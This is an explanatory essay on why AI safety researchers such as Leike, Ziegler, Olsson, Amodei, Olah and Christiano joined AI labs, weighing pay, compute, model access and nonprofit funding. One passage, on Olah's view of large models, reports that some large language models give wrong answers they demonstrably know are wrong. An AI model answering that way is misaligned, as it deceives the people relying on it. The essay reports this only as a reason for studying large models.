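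FHI's difficulty was unpredictable funding. Most of its money came from academic grants, which arrived irregularly, and it had only £327,000 in unrestricted funds, enough for about four months. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI could seldom offer someone a job without making it depend on a grant application, or promise to keep paying a researcher whose grant was about to end. In March 2017 the foundation gave FHI $1,995,425 (about £1.6 million), of which £1 million was for reserves. Jan Leike had left a few months earlier for DeepMind, where his job didn't depend on grants. In 2018 the foundation gave FHI another $13.4 million over three years.

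| Recipient | Year | Open Philanthropy's grant | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2015 | $1,186,000 towards the research competition | – |
| CHAI | 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.1 million |
| MIRI | 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $500,000 |
| FHI | 2017 | $1,995,425, half of it or more for reserves | – |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years | $10 million |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million |
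| FHI | 2018 | $13.4 million over three years | $4.5 million |
| MIRI | 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | $1.3 million |

### $30 million for OpenAI

Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in March 2017. The grant paid $10 million a year, almost as much as Farquhar had expected the whole field to spend in 2017.

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a general grant and a partnership. It expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more alignment research.

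The foundation thought that the few companies and institutes trying to build transformative AI would greatly influence how safe it was, and it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best placed. It believed that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. It also thought a close relationship with such a lab could make safety research more respectable and give leading researchers better careers in it. The foundation, the most important donor to the outside organisations, was therefore openly trying to make safety jobs in the labs more attractive.

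The foundation disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation.

Amodei, Olsson and Christiano had all joined OpenAI before the announcement, so the grant can't be why they joined. Ziegler joined after it. Most of the money didn't go to safety work either. OpenAI's safety team had about six people in November 2018, and at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each, they would have cost $1.8 million a year, less than a fifth of the yearly payment.

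The grant soon attracted objections. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* argues that OpenAI hardly needed the $30 million, which was only about 3 per cent of the money it expected to have. On this argument, OpenAI must have wanted something else in return for a board seat, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement, which would lead people who trusted the foundation to trust OpenAI as a safety project.

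Later critics had a similar worry. Many belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often follow the foundation's judgement. They feared that the foundation's approval had encouraged talented people to join OpenAI, where some sped up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders replied that the board seat was cheap and gave alignment more weight inside OpenAI, and that those recruits did valuable safety work. Both sides tended to agree that the recruits mattered more than the $30 million.

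Outsiders can't easily judge how much Karnofsky achieved on the board. Years later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's overall effect on the world was highly debatable, and he didn't count the grant among the foundation's best. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which by then included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, fired Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

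The claim about endorsement is plausible, since newcomers often rely on people they trust when choosing an employer. But the evidence for it is mostly the impressions of people in the movement. The claim also describes an effect on OpenAI's reputation, which could matter to a researcher regardless of how much money nonprofits had.

### What donations couldn't easily buy

Universities can be slow to turn a gift into the help a research group needs. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* describes how the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit, could avoid this delay by hiring people on CHAI's behalf. BERI had already provided web developers and event organisers, and a grant of $403,890 in July 2017 was meant to pay for more such help, possibly including research engineers. A later Open Philanthropy grant of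 $705,000 included a year's support for machine-learning researchers employed by BERI.

Engineers were one of the main things the labs offered, and CHAI needed a second organisation to get them. Money for students was simpler: Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation.)

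Oxford had stricter rules. The Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy group there, needed the money for a whole four- or five-year contract before it could hire anyone. A centre under such a rule would need several hundred thousand dollars in hand for each new post, while a company can pay a new employee out of next year's budget.

Open Philanthropy was also reluctant to provide most of any group's income. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and it seems to have done so. Its two MIRI grants came to about $2.6 million for 2019, or 54 per cent of that year's planned spending. It was comfortable giving OpenAI so much partly because OpenAI had plenty of other money.

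A group with several donors is less likely to collapse when one loses interest. But under the policy, MIRI had to raise the other half from people who couldn't spend 100 hours studying its research. At best, MIRI had to spend time fundraising, and each new donor had to repeat some of the foundation's checks. At worst, nobody filled the gap, and good work that the foundation could have paid for didn't happen.

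Fundraising took up senior people's time outside the labs, while researchers at DeepMind didn't have to raise money from donors. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, told the foundation that he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI had $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. One of the foundation's reasons for the grant was the large amount of time MIRI's staff had spent helping with the 2016 review.

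### Was the field short of money or of people?

By 2018 many people in the field thought its main problem was a talent gap, meaning that donors or companies would pay for more posts than there were qualified people to fill. When Wiblin asked whether someone should take a well-paid job and donate to AI safety, Leike told him and Harris that the talent gap was "so much larger than the funding gap" that he wouldn't worry about putting in more money. DeepMind's safety team wanted to hire more people with doctorates in machine learning, but too few of them were excited about safety.

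Leike was in a good position to judge the supply of researchers, but Alphabet funded his team. Someone at a nonprofit with six months of funding left might have answered differently.

The nonprofits' reserves partly support his view. The established groups were financially comfortable, but some of the newer ones were not. At the end of 2018, MIRI had enough money for about 1.5 years and CHAI for about two, counting promised grants. FHI seemed to need people more than money. Ought had only about half a year's spending in reserve.

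MIRI had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve in 2016, more than a year's spending, but it still had a funding gap. It wanted to double its research team, and a careful director won't hire someone for the long term on money that will run out in 15 months.

Surveys of leaders of effective altruism organisations are consistent with Leike's view. When 80,000 Hours surveyed them in 2017 and 2018, they generally reported more trouble finding the right people than finding money. The surveys covered many causes besides AI, and they missed anyone whose organisation had never found a donor.

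The two shortages are also hard to separate, because money can attract people. MIRI, for example, paid Edward Kmett an unusually high salary, and many companies would have been glad to employ him. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends so that programmers could leave their jobs and spend three to six months retraining for safety work. The stipends might produce engineers fairly quickly, but not research scientists, since a doctorate begun in 2017 would rarely be finished before 2021.

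Judging from these records, money was probably scarce for almost everyone in 2015 and much less scarce at MIRI, CHAI and FHI by 2018. MIRI was recruiting at that point and offered Ziegler a job. If a lack of funds had been pushing qualified people into the labs, all three organizations should have been turning such people away. The shortage of money probably did more to keep new groups from forming than to limit existing ones. Someone who wanted to do deep-learning research on alignment with a few engineers, outside both the labs and the universities, had almost nowhere to apply.

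### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy alone spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, seven times what the whole field spent in 2016. In January 2021 it had renewed its support for CHAI with a grant that Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists as $11,955,246 over five years, about twice the original yearly rate. Open Philanthropy has also paid for computing power, including $2.6 million over three years for Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. No university group in the field had a compute grant that large in 2016.

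The largest potential donor is now the OpenAI Foundation, whose 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion after the 2025 restructuring. It has promised to spend $25 billion, partly on technical ways to protect society from the risks of AI. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of the foundation's wealth is in shares, not cash it can give away. One of its first rounds of grants gave $40.5 million, about six times the field's entire spending in 2016, to nonprofits doing work such as civic engagement.

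## What reasons did the researchers themselves give?

MIRI had enough money in 2018 to offer Daniel Ziegler a job, but he chose OpenAI and explained why in an interview about four months after he started. Jan Leike, Catherine Olsson, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah have also spoken publicly about how they came to work at a lab. Most of them talked mainly about the kind of research they wanted to do, and only Olsson named pay among her reasons.

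### Leike's change of mind about theory

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he had gone to FHI because he wanted to do theoretical research, the focus of his doctorate. He then came to think that experiments were more valuable for safety, and that DeepMind was therefore "a better place for me to be". He said he had changed his mind because few people were doing experimental safety work, there was plenty of it to do, and he found it easier to make progress that way. He still thought other people should work on theory.

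In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike said he became interested in safety around 2012, during his master's degree. He didn't yet know what might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, so he looked for a subject that wouldn't become outdated.

Leike chose AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI predicts what will happen next by running every possible computer program and taking a weighted average of their predictions. It then searches every possible sequence of actions and picks the best. No real computer could do this, but mathematicians can prove things about it. Leike proved that AIXI isn't optimal in any objective sense, because its optimality depends on which abstract computer is used to define it. He also worked with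 MIRI on a result about agents like AIXI that have to predict one another, so he had first-hand experience of MIRI's kind of research.

Then deep reinforcement learning began to work. DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari games, AlphaGo followed, and Leike concluded that the method "was going somewhere". His mathematical training was little help with it. Existing theory suggested that the method shouldn't really work at all, and researchers could construct problems with only two states on which much simpler versions failed. He could try to build a better theory, which many smart people had already attempted, or run experiments on existing agents.

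The dates don't fit this story perfectly. The main DQN paper came out in 2015 and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, probably before Leike started at FHI, where he still planned to work on theory. It may have taken him some months to draw the conclusion, or he may have simplified the story a little by 2019. Both accounts give the same reason, though.

Leike didn't explain what made DeepMind better for experiments. It could have been the computing power, the research engineers, or colleagues who were already working on deep reinforcement learning. Computing power alone is unlikely to explain his early work there, since a run of the Atari experiment he published in 2017 cost about $25.

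Leike mentioned money, but not as his own motive. When Wiblin asked what someone with machine-learning skills could do if they gave up on safety research, Leike replied that lots of people "just want to throw money at you" and that such a person would easily find a comfortable, well-paid job.

### Ziegler's two offers

Ziegler came to safety through effective altruism. Towards the end of his degree, he was looking for a career where he could do some good with computer science, and he became convinced that AI would matter a great deal. He first planned to do safety research at a university.

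He gave Wiblin and Harris three reasons for going on leave from Stanford. The first was that he knew too little machine learning. The second, which he thought was probably more important, was that he had no vision of his own for safety research. He expected to find small projects that "rhymed with AI safety" but nothing that would make a big difference. The third was a genetic test suggesting that he had a rare heart condition, which turned out to be a false alarm.

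He took a couple of months off and helped a little with a project at CHAI. He had always liked building software, so he looked for a research engineering job at a safety organisation and applied to OpenAI and MIRI. Both made offers, and he picked OpenAI because its safety team had what seemed to him "the most promising and the most valuable approach". He had to compare the approaches himself, but he didn't have to find his own research question, which was what had worried him about Stanford.

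Olsson, who was interviewed with him, asked what the approach was supposed to achieve. Ziegler answered that AI systems might soon outperform people at many intellectual tasks, and that companies and governments would have strong incentives to use them. He didn't want that to happen before anyone knew how to specify what the systems should do. Learning from human feedback was a direct attempt to solve this problem.

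In that explanation Ziegler compared OpenAI's and MIRI's research plans, but not their salaries. OpenAI probably offered him more money, so he likely had both financial and research reasons to choose it. We can't tell from his account whether he would have gone to OpenAI for less than MIRI was offering.

He also thought the job had been a much more effective path than a doctorate and agreed that he was learning more in it. Neither he nor Olsson wanted to move to London, where DeepMind was based.

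### Olsson's way out of a doctorate

Olsson was unhappy in her doctorate at New York University for a long time before she worked out why. Her laboratory and project seemed good, but she found the work "kind of solitary and kind of slow paced", and she wasn't trying to bring about any particular result in the world. She would have left after two years if the university had been as relaxed about leave as Stanford. Instead she spent a third year trying to make the doctorate work.

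She expected to end up doing data science at a company she didn't care about, where she would at least work with other people and see results sooner. In the spring of 2016 she wrote to several places, including OpenAI, where she knew Greg Brockman slightly from MIT. He told her OpenAI was hiring software engineers. She did some trial work for it in the afternoons and evenings, then moved to San Francisco before she had a firm job offer, knowing that the city had other employers she liked.

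Deep learning was on the rise, and she thought it was a good time to get into it "just for ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". She mentioned safety after that. Friends of hers were worried about the long-term effects of AI, so she thought she would go somewhere that people were discussing the subject to learn more. She realised only after she arrived how few people were thinking very seriously about the long term, which inspired her to steer her career that way.

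This is the plainest statement about pay from any of the five, but it concerns deep learning as a whole, not the difference between OpenAI and a nonprofit. The alternative Olsson described was a dull data science job, which might also have paid well. She became a safety researcher partly because she had taken a job in deep learning, so pay helped bring her into the field but did not draw her away from MIRI or CHAI.

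### Amodei on the people at OpenAI

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said he joined OpenAI in about July 2016 because it had several really talented researchers and seemed a good place to think about safety "in the context of AI research that's already being done". He had worked at Google before, so he was comparing one lab with another.

His earlier move into AI was a bigger change. He had a doctorate in physics and had studied the brain to understand intelligence. By the end of a short postdoc, AI was working much better than when he had started, and he decided he would learn more by building parts of an intelligent system than by studying "the messiness of the brain".

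OpenAI's Universe project illustrates what Amodei meant by doing safety research alongside other research. It let an agent play thousands of browser games by looking at the screen. Amodei was excited about it as a safety test because he could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and see how it misbehaved. OpenAI later scaled the project back for technical reasons, but the safety team would have struggled to build anything like it alone. At the time of the interview, the team was just Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to start.

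Amodei's view of safety research also suited work at a lab. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) reports that he thought the most valuable safety research would also help with present-day problems and could be done like any other machine learning research. Amodei told Wiblin that he disagreed with people at places like MIRI who thought disaster was likely, or that avoiding it meant solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. Someone with those opinions would have had little reason to join MIRI even if it had paid as much as Google.

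When Wiblin asked what a nonprofit would do with the profits if it built an extremely valuable AI, Amodei also said that he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI". He was imagining a future in which money might mean something quite different, not talking about his salary.

More tellingly, Olah recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that Amodei, as a graduate student, gave a "fiscally irresponsible amount of his stipend" to GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. Olah is a friend of Amodei's and may have described him generously. Someone who gives a lot away can still want a high salary so they can give more.

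### Olah's question about neural networks

Olah received $100,000 from the Thiel Fellowship, which pays people under 20 to work on ambitious projects, and spent about a year on 3D printers before he turned to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, ran seminars in Toronto to practise his material, and Olah attended just as deep learning was taking off. Neural networks could do things that nobody knew how to program, and Olah kept thinking about what was going on inside them, which nobody could explain.

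Olah then looked for a place to work on it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was looking for doctoral students in Montreal, and Olah spent about a week writing him an email. Bengio accepted him, but Olah didn't take up the place. After Olah gave a talk at Google, Jeff Dean, one of its best-known engineers, offered him an internship, which lasted two years.

Olah's academic alternative, a doctorate under Bengio, was about as good as anyone in deep learning could have had. But he explained his career by the question that obsessed him, which he could have pursued at a university or a lab. He told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he cared about it for safety reasons and also because it was such a crazy fact about the world.

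### The case for working where the large models are

Olah gave a much more practical argument when he discussed Anthropic in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He had announced his move from Google Brain to OpenAI shortly before Olsson mentioned it in November 2018, and had since left OpenAI to help start Anthropic.

He assumed that companies would build larger and larger models whatever safety researchers did. He also thought that large models differed in kind from small ones. Some of the largest language models, for instance, would give a wrong answer to a question when they demonstrably knew the right one. Researchers couldn't study that in small models, which struggled to produce coherent text. If the most valuable safety research needed large models, researchers could either wait for someone else to build them or help to build their own.

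Olah thought that "safety research playing catch-up is a losing game", and estimated that waiting would leave safety researchers one to three years behind. Academic groups would be closer to three years behind, because many of them, he guessed, had only a couple of GPUs and no experience of training even moderately large models. Even safety researchers at a company that trained large models might be six months to a year behind if they didn't work closely with the people training them. The models needed special infrastructure and were expensive to run, and perhaps only the people who had trained them knew how to use them.

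Olah made the strongest case of the five for compute and model access, but he made it on behalf of a new company that was advertising jobs. He noted that the delays he described were his own estimates.

Interpretability, his own specialty, also needed less compute than most. He said that if one group trained a model and shared it safely, many others could study it. Interpretability researchers study circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together do some job. The largest circuit they had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He cheerfully admitted to a selfish interest in promoting interpretability as the answer for people with small budgets.

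Leike's emphasis changed over the years as well. His 2018 description of a working day at DeepMind didn't mention compute. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Later in 2021, Jeremie Harris introduced him in *AI alignment at OpenAI* as someone who worked directly with GPT-3, and reported that he favoured experiments on live systems.

By 2023 Leike was co-leading Superalignment, OpenAI's project on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the project 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then. He told 80,000 Hours that simple ideas in deep learning often work very well with enough compute, and that he expected this to be partly true of alignment. He wanted to use the compute to help people judge a model's work and to run interpretability methods over whole networks. He hoped to eventually run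 an AI system that could do alignment research itself.

Leike added that OpenAI had a comparative advantage in strategies that used a lot of compute. Choosing a research plan on that basis is sensible, but it means an employer's resources can influence what a researcher thinks is worth doing. Leike's enthusiasm for compute in 2023 may therefore have come from seven years of working at labs, and it is weak evidence of why he joined one in 2016.

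### Being there when someone builds AGI

In 2019 Leike told the Future of Life Institute that people who worked on alignment should be part of the project that builds AGI: "Be there and have impact while that happens." This reason for working at a lab had nothing to do with its budget. He expected alignment to depend on the whole training procedure, so safety researchers had to know the technology in detail. He didn't think a lab could add safety at the end, or that theorists could make everything go well by advising on the choice of algorithm.

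More donations would have let MIRI or CHAI rent GPUs and hire engineers, but either would have had to become a lab or work very closely with one to be part of the project that builds AGI. Others besides Leike were thinking about this. 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* discussed how important it is for the best safety team to end up in the company with the best machine-learning team.

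Olsson doubted the vaguer versions of this idea, telling Wiblin and Harris that "simply standing nearby and caring" would have no particular effect on a lab. She said that someone who wanted to influence a lab should first learn what leads organisations to make safe or unsafe decisions and then get into a position of power. Ziegler, however, thought that the more people in a lab who cared about safety, the better, and he felt that his colleagues listened to him even though he was an engineer and not a research scientist.

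### The reasons side by side

In the table, "reason" means the person named the factor when explaining the move. "Remark" means they mentioned it in another context, sometimes years later. A dash means it wasn't part of their explanation.

| Researcher and move | Compute | Model access | Pay | Job security | Research direction | Colleagues | Speed of work | Influence on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
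| Leike, FHI to DeepMind | Remark | – | Remark | – | Reason | Remark | – | Remark |
| Ziegler, Stanford to OpenAI | – | – | – | – | Reason | Remark | Remark | Remark |
| Olsson, New York University to OpenAI | – | – | Reason | – | – | Reason | Reason | Remark |
| Amodei, Google to OpenAI | – | – | Remark | – | Reason | Reason | – | – |
| Olah, independent work to Google Brain | Remark | Remark | – | – | Reason | – | – | – |

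Research direction comes up most often, but it's also the broadest of the eight reasons. A researcher who says that experiments are the best way to make AI safe has chosen work that needs GPUs, engineers and models, and may never think of compute as a separate reason. Leike's account can be read this way. Ziegler's is harder to read this way, because MIRI was also hiring engineers and he was comparing what the two organisations wanted to find out.

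None of the researchers in the table cited job security, which is a little surprising because Leike, for one, had left an institute with unpredictable funding. He may not have cared about it, or he may have had no reason to mention it.

### How far to trust these accounts

People rarely say in public that they took a job for the money, and these five had more reason than most to avoid saying it. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do good with their careers, and its listeners would have found it odd to hear a guest talk about a signing bonus. This makes Olsson's remark about pay more convincing, because she had nothing to gain from it. The others' silence about pay is much weaker evidence of what motivated them.

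The reasons researchers gave also depended on what they were asked. Leike was asked which career decisions he thought he had got right, and in reply he explained why he left FHI. People naturally answer that question with a story about good judgement, and salary hardly fits in such a story.

Employers may also have affected the answers without telling anyone what to say. Wiblin interviewed Amodei in OpenAI's office, and the published interview included an invitation for listeners to get in touch about joining the safety team. Leike ended his 2019 interview by encouraging people to apply to DeepMind. Amodei and Leike both wanted to attract researchers who cared about safety, which gave them a reason to talk about the research rather than dwell on anything that disappointed them.

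Memory is less of a problem for Ziegler because he had been at OpenAI for only four months when he gave his reasons. Amodei was looking back about a year, Leike more than a year and Olsson about two. Olah was describing decisions he had made at least six years earlier, and by then he was well known for the work that followed from them.

Five people is also a very small sample, and all of them had joined a lab. Podcasts tend to invite guests whose careers have gone well, so they probably would not have invited someone who joined a lab for the salary and left safety research a year later. A researcher who chose MIRI instead of a lab could honestly give the same reason as Ziegler, that they went where the research looked most promising.

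People whose reasons conflicted would be more informative. If someone took a large pay cut to follow a research direction, or gave up a promising direction for a better-paid job, the choice would show whether pay or research mattered more to them.

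## Does what people did fit the material explanation?

Some people faced that kind of conflict. Ilya Sutskever turned down far larger offers to work at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit with no other staff. Checking whether each material reason would have led to such choices is a better test than relying on the reasons people gave in interviews.

If pay decided where researchers worked, they should have taken their highest offer. If compute decided it, people who ran experiments should have moved to labs while theorists stayed outside. If researchers joined labs because outside organisations lacked donations, those organisations should have had no posts to offer. And if researchers joined labs to use models that outsiders couldn't, the moves should have become more common after February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2.

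### Who took the highest offer?

The choices of Daniel Ziegler and Jan Leike fit the pay explanation. Ziegler probably took the higher-paying of his two offers, and Leike's income probably rose several times over when he left Oxford for DeepMind.

Other choices fit the material explanation badly. Abram Demski and Ryan Carey went to MIRI in 2016, when its research fellows earned less than $100,000. Jaime Fernández Fisac and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Berkeley graduates who had worked on AI, became assistant professors in 2020, when a lab could have paid them much more. Labs would surely have been interested in those two, but there is no public evidence that any of the four had an offer from one.

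Sutskever had better offers, but he still earned $1.9 million in his first year at OpenAI. He is a poor guide to what a postdoctoral researcher on an Oxford salary would do, because someone who doesn't care about earning more than $2 million can still care a great deal about being able to afford a flat.

The people who cared most about money may also be missing from the evidence, because someone who left safety research for a job improving Facebook's advertising would no longer count as a safety researcher.

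### Academics leaving for industry

Alignment researchers were joining labs at a time when AI academics in general were leaving for companies. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted the professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They searched LinkedIn for professors' profiles, partly using the names of 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences. They found 4,086 people who had held a tenured or tenure-track post and checked their profiles for new jobs at companies.

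Of the 211 professors who left, 149 went to work for companies and 62 founded start-ups. A third also kept a university post, so they didn't have to choose between university and industry. Only one professor left in 2004, but 40 left in each of 2017 and 2018. Universities also lost more of their best-known researchers in the later years. Between 2005 and 2011, the professors who left accounted for about 5 per cent of all citations to AI professors at their universities, and by 2018 they accounted for almost 19 per cent.

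The true number was probably higher, since the LinkedIn sample covered only about 71 per cent of AI professors at four universities Gofman and Jin checked. Even so, most professors stayed, and a university lost on average only about 1 per cent of its AI professors a year over the period.

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) followed 60,701 researchers through the affiliations on their papers. About 8 per cent (4,751) moved from academia to industry, and some moved the other way. Deep learning researchers and the most cited researchers were more likely to move to industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data, and they acknowledged that without it they couldn't separate researchers' own preferences, including a wish for higher pay, from a need for the companies' resources.

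Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked published papers to US Census records of jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019, and moves out of universities accelerated around 2017. The earnings of researchers who left academia for good rose by 63 per cent relative to those of similar academics who changed jobs within it.

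The pay gap between industry and academia was much larger for the best-paid researchers. The top 1 per cent in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, up from $595,000 in 2001, while top academics' pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. A postdoctoral researcher moving to a lab could expect a larger percentage rise than the average of 63 per cent, because postdoctoral pay was low.

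Higher pay alone doesn't explain the timing very well. Top industry pay rose sharply after AlexNet's success in 2012, but the moves accelerated about five years later, around the time Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT uses. Offers to ordinary researchers may have improved later than offers to stars, which could explain the delay. The companies that paid most also tended to have the most compute, so even good earnings data can't show whether pay or compute attracted people.

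### Did safety researchers move more than their peers?

Many of the safety researchers' known traits would have made them likely to join a company anyway. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) reports that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were generally the most likely to move to industry. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier cites a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations.

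Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah joined DeepMind early in their careers, from Oxford, Harvard and Berkeley. Gofman and Jin found that Google and DeepMind together hired 22 professors, more than any other company; Amazon hired 16 and Microsoft 12. Joining DeepMind from a good university in those years doesn't need an explanation specific to safety.

It is harder to say whether safety researchers moved at a higher rate than other AI researchers, because the figures for the two groups aren't comparable. By Sebastian Farquhar's estimates, between a third and a half of the technical safety researchers he counted were at labs at the end of 2016. Akcigit and colleagues put 68 per cent of AI researchers in industry three years later, but they counted every job outside a college or university as industry. By that definition, everyone in Farquhar's count worked in industry, including MIRI's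 staff.

The three graduates in CHAI's July 2020 announcement are a fairer sample in one respect, because nobody chose them for having joined a lab. One went to a lab and two to universities, but three people are far too few to give a rate. A proper comparison would start with everyone who had published on safety by 2016 and match each with an AI researcher of the same age, subject and reputation. Without that comparison, there is no good evidence that safety researchers were more likely to leave than their peers.

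Some alignment researchers chose an unusual kind of employer. Akcigit and colleagues found that the rise in departures came from young researchers going to companies with at least 1,000 employees and at least 20 years in business. OpenAI was about a year old and had around 50 staff when Christiano and Catherine Olsson joined.

They also gave up less than most academics who leave for industry. Researchers who moved to industry permanently wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year and took out many more patents. But Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving kept publishing, so they could have a lab's salary and equipment without losing one of the main attractions of a university.

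### Did the experimenters go and the theorists stay?

Christiano is a particularly useful test of the compute explanation because he both joined a lab and left it. He had a doctorate in learning theory, spent four years running experiments at OpenAI, and then left to return to theory. The explanation predicts this, since a theorist needs little computing power and can work almost anywhere.

He gave a slightly different account to TIME. Experimental work on alignment was undeveloped when he joined, and he thought that at OpenAI he could help get it started and put some very basic ideas into practice. He and his colleagues began with simulated robots and computer games because deep reinforcement learning worked best there. They turned to language models at about the time OpenAI was training the first GPT. So he joined a lab to do experiments, but they cost only about $25 a run.

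The prediction also holds for Demski, a theorist who went to MIRI, and for Ziegler, an engineer who went to OpenAI. It fails for Carey, who joined MIRI's machine-learning team, and arguably for Irving, who wrote a mostly theoretical paper on debate while at OpenAI.

However, experimenters might have joined labs for the engineers rather than the compute, and the pattern of moves would look the same. If compute had been the main attraction, moves should have peaked when experiments became expensive, but Christiano and Leike had already joined by early 2017.

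### Did moves rise after labs began to withhold models?

The access explanation fits the timing of the moves worst. Of the six first moves into labs, only Shah's came after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and he went to DeepMind, where he wouldn't have had special access to OpenAI's models.

Many academics were already moving to industry by then. In Gofman and Jin's count, the number of professors leaving reached 40 a year in 2017, when outsiders could still download most of the models that academics wanted to study. OpenAI's safety team grew from two people in mid-2017 to four subteams by April 2019. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 only two months earlier, so it must have hired most of those people before the announcement.

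Leike's move from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021 fits the material explanation better, because he went on to work directly with GPT-3. But Christiano, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who were among the people best placed to study GPT-3, left OpenAI at around the same time and gave up their access to it. Anyone who explains Leike's arrival by access to the model also has to explain their departures.

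### What happened when donors had more money?

MIRI had financial reserves and was hiring in 2018, so the prediction that organisations outside the labs had no posts was wrong by then, at least for people who liked MIRI's research. A better test of the material explanation came in 2021, when the field suddenly had much more money. If a lack of funding elsewhere had kept researchers in labs, some of them should have left then.

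Rising cryptocurrency prices had made several donors much richer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, increased his grants to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, much of it for AI safety, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. MIRI received about $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. The larger gift would have covered about three years of MIRI's spending, and the smaller one most of a year.

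### The Alignment Research Center

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) three months later. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021), he wrote that "for now it's just me", but he hoped to build a small team. His research was theoretical, and he thought there was a good chance that it would bring large improvements within a few years and that leading labs would adopt them.

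He told TIME that his biggest reason for leaving OpenAI was that he wanted to return to theory. The timing had more to do with several of his collaborators having just left to found Anthropic, which weakened his reasons to stay and made him want to be somewhere he could work with people elsewhere. He said he had also thought a little about influencing policy, and he didn't mention money.

ARC needed very little money. By July 2022 it had received just over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, which is roughly what MIRI spent per research fellow in 2016. Donors could have given Christiano that much in 2017, since he had already won a Future of Life Institute grant and was advising Open Philanthropy. So neither a lack of money in 2017 nor the new money in 2021 explains why he joined and later left.

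ARC also got some access to closed models when OpenAI and Anthropic asked it to test models for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release them. Christiano thought labs had good reasons to want such tests, but that knowing people at both companies had made the arrangement particularly easy. A researcher who had never worked at a lab could hardly have counted on the same access.

OpenAI let ARC try early versions of GPT-4 but didn't let it fine-tune them. The testing group later became a separate nonprofit called METR, as METR's *Paul Christiano* describes.

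### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, seems to have started in 2019 but did not grow quickly until 2021. Its founders presented it as a place for applied alignment research, which meant testing techniques on existing models in the hope that they would also work on more powerful ones. Buck Shlegeris, one of the founders, had worked at MIRI, so Redwood was not made up only of people who had left a lab.

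In late 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Redwood about $9.4 million, compared with a total of $6.4 million in its 2017 and 2019 grants to MIRI. Redwood spent the money on deep-learning experiments on alignment, with engineers to help run them. This kind of work had been the hardest to find outside a lab or a university.

Ziegler, who had chosen OpenAI over MIRI in 2018, later went to work at Redwood. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), he and his colleagues tried to stop a language model, EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, from writing story continuations in which someone was injured. They trained a second model to detect injuries and paid people to search for passages that it missed. Other researchers at Redwood worked out how the smallest GPT-2 model completes a certain kind of sentence. Neither project required access to a lab's unreleased model.

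Ziegler's move is the best evidence for the funding explanation. In 2018 he wanted a practical engineering job on a safety plan he believed in, and only one of his two options, OpenAI, offered that. Three years later donors were funding another organization that offered such work, and he took a job there. But he may have had other reasons, and most of the people at OpenAI and DeepMind stayed where they were or joined a different lab.

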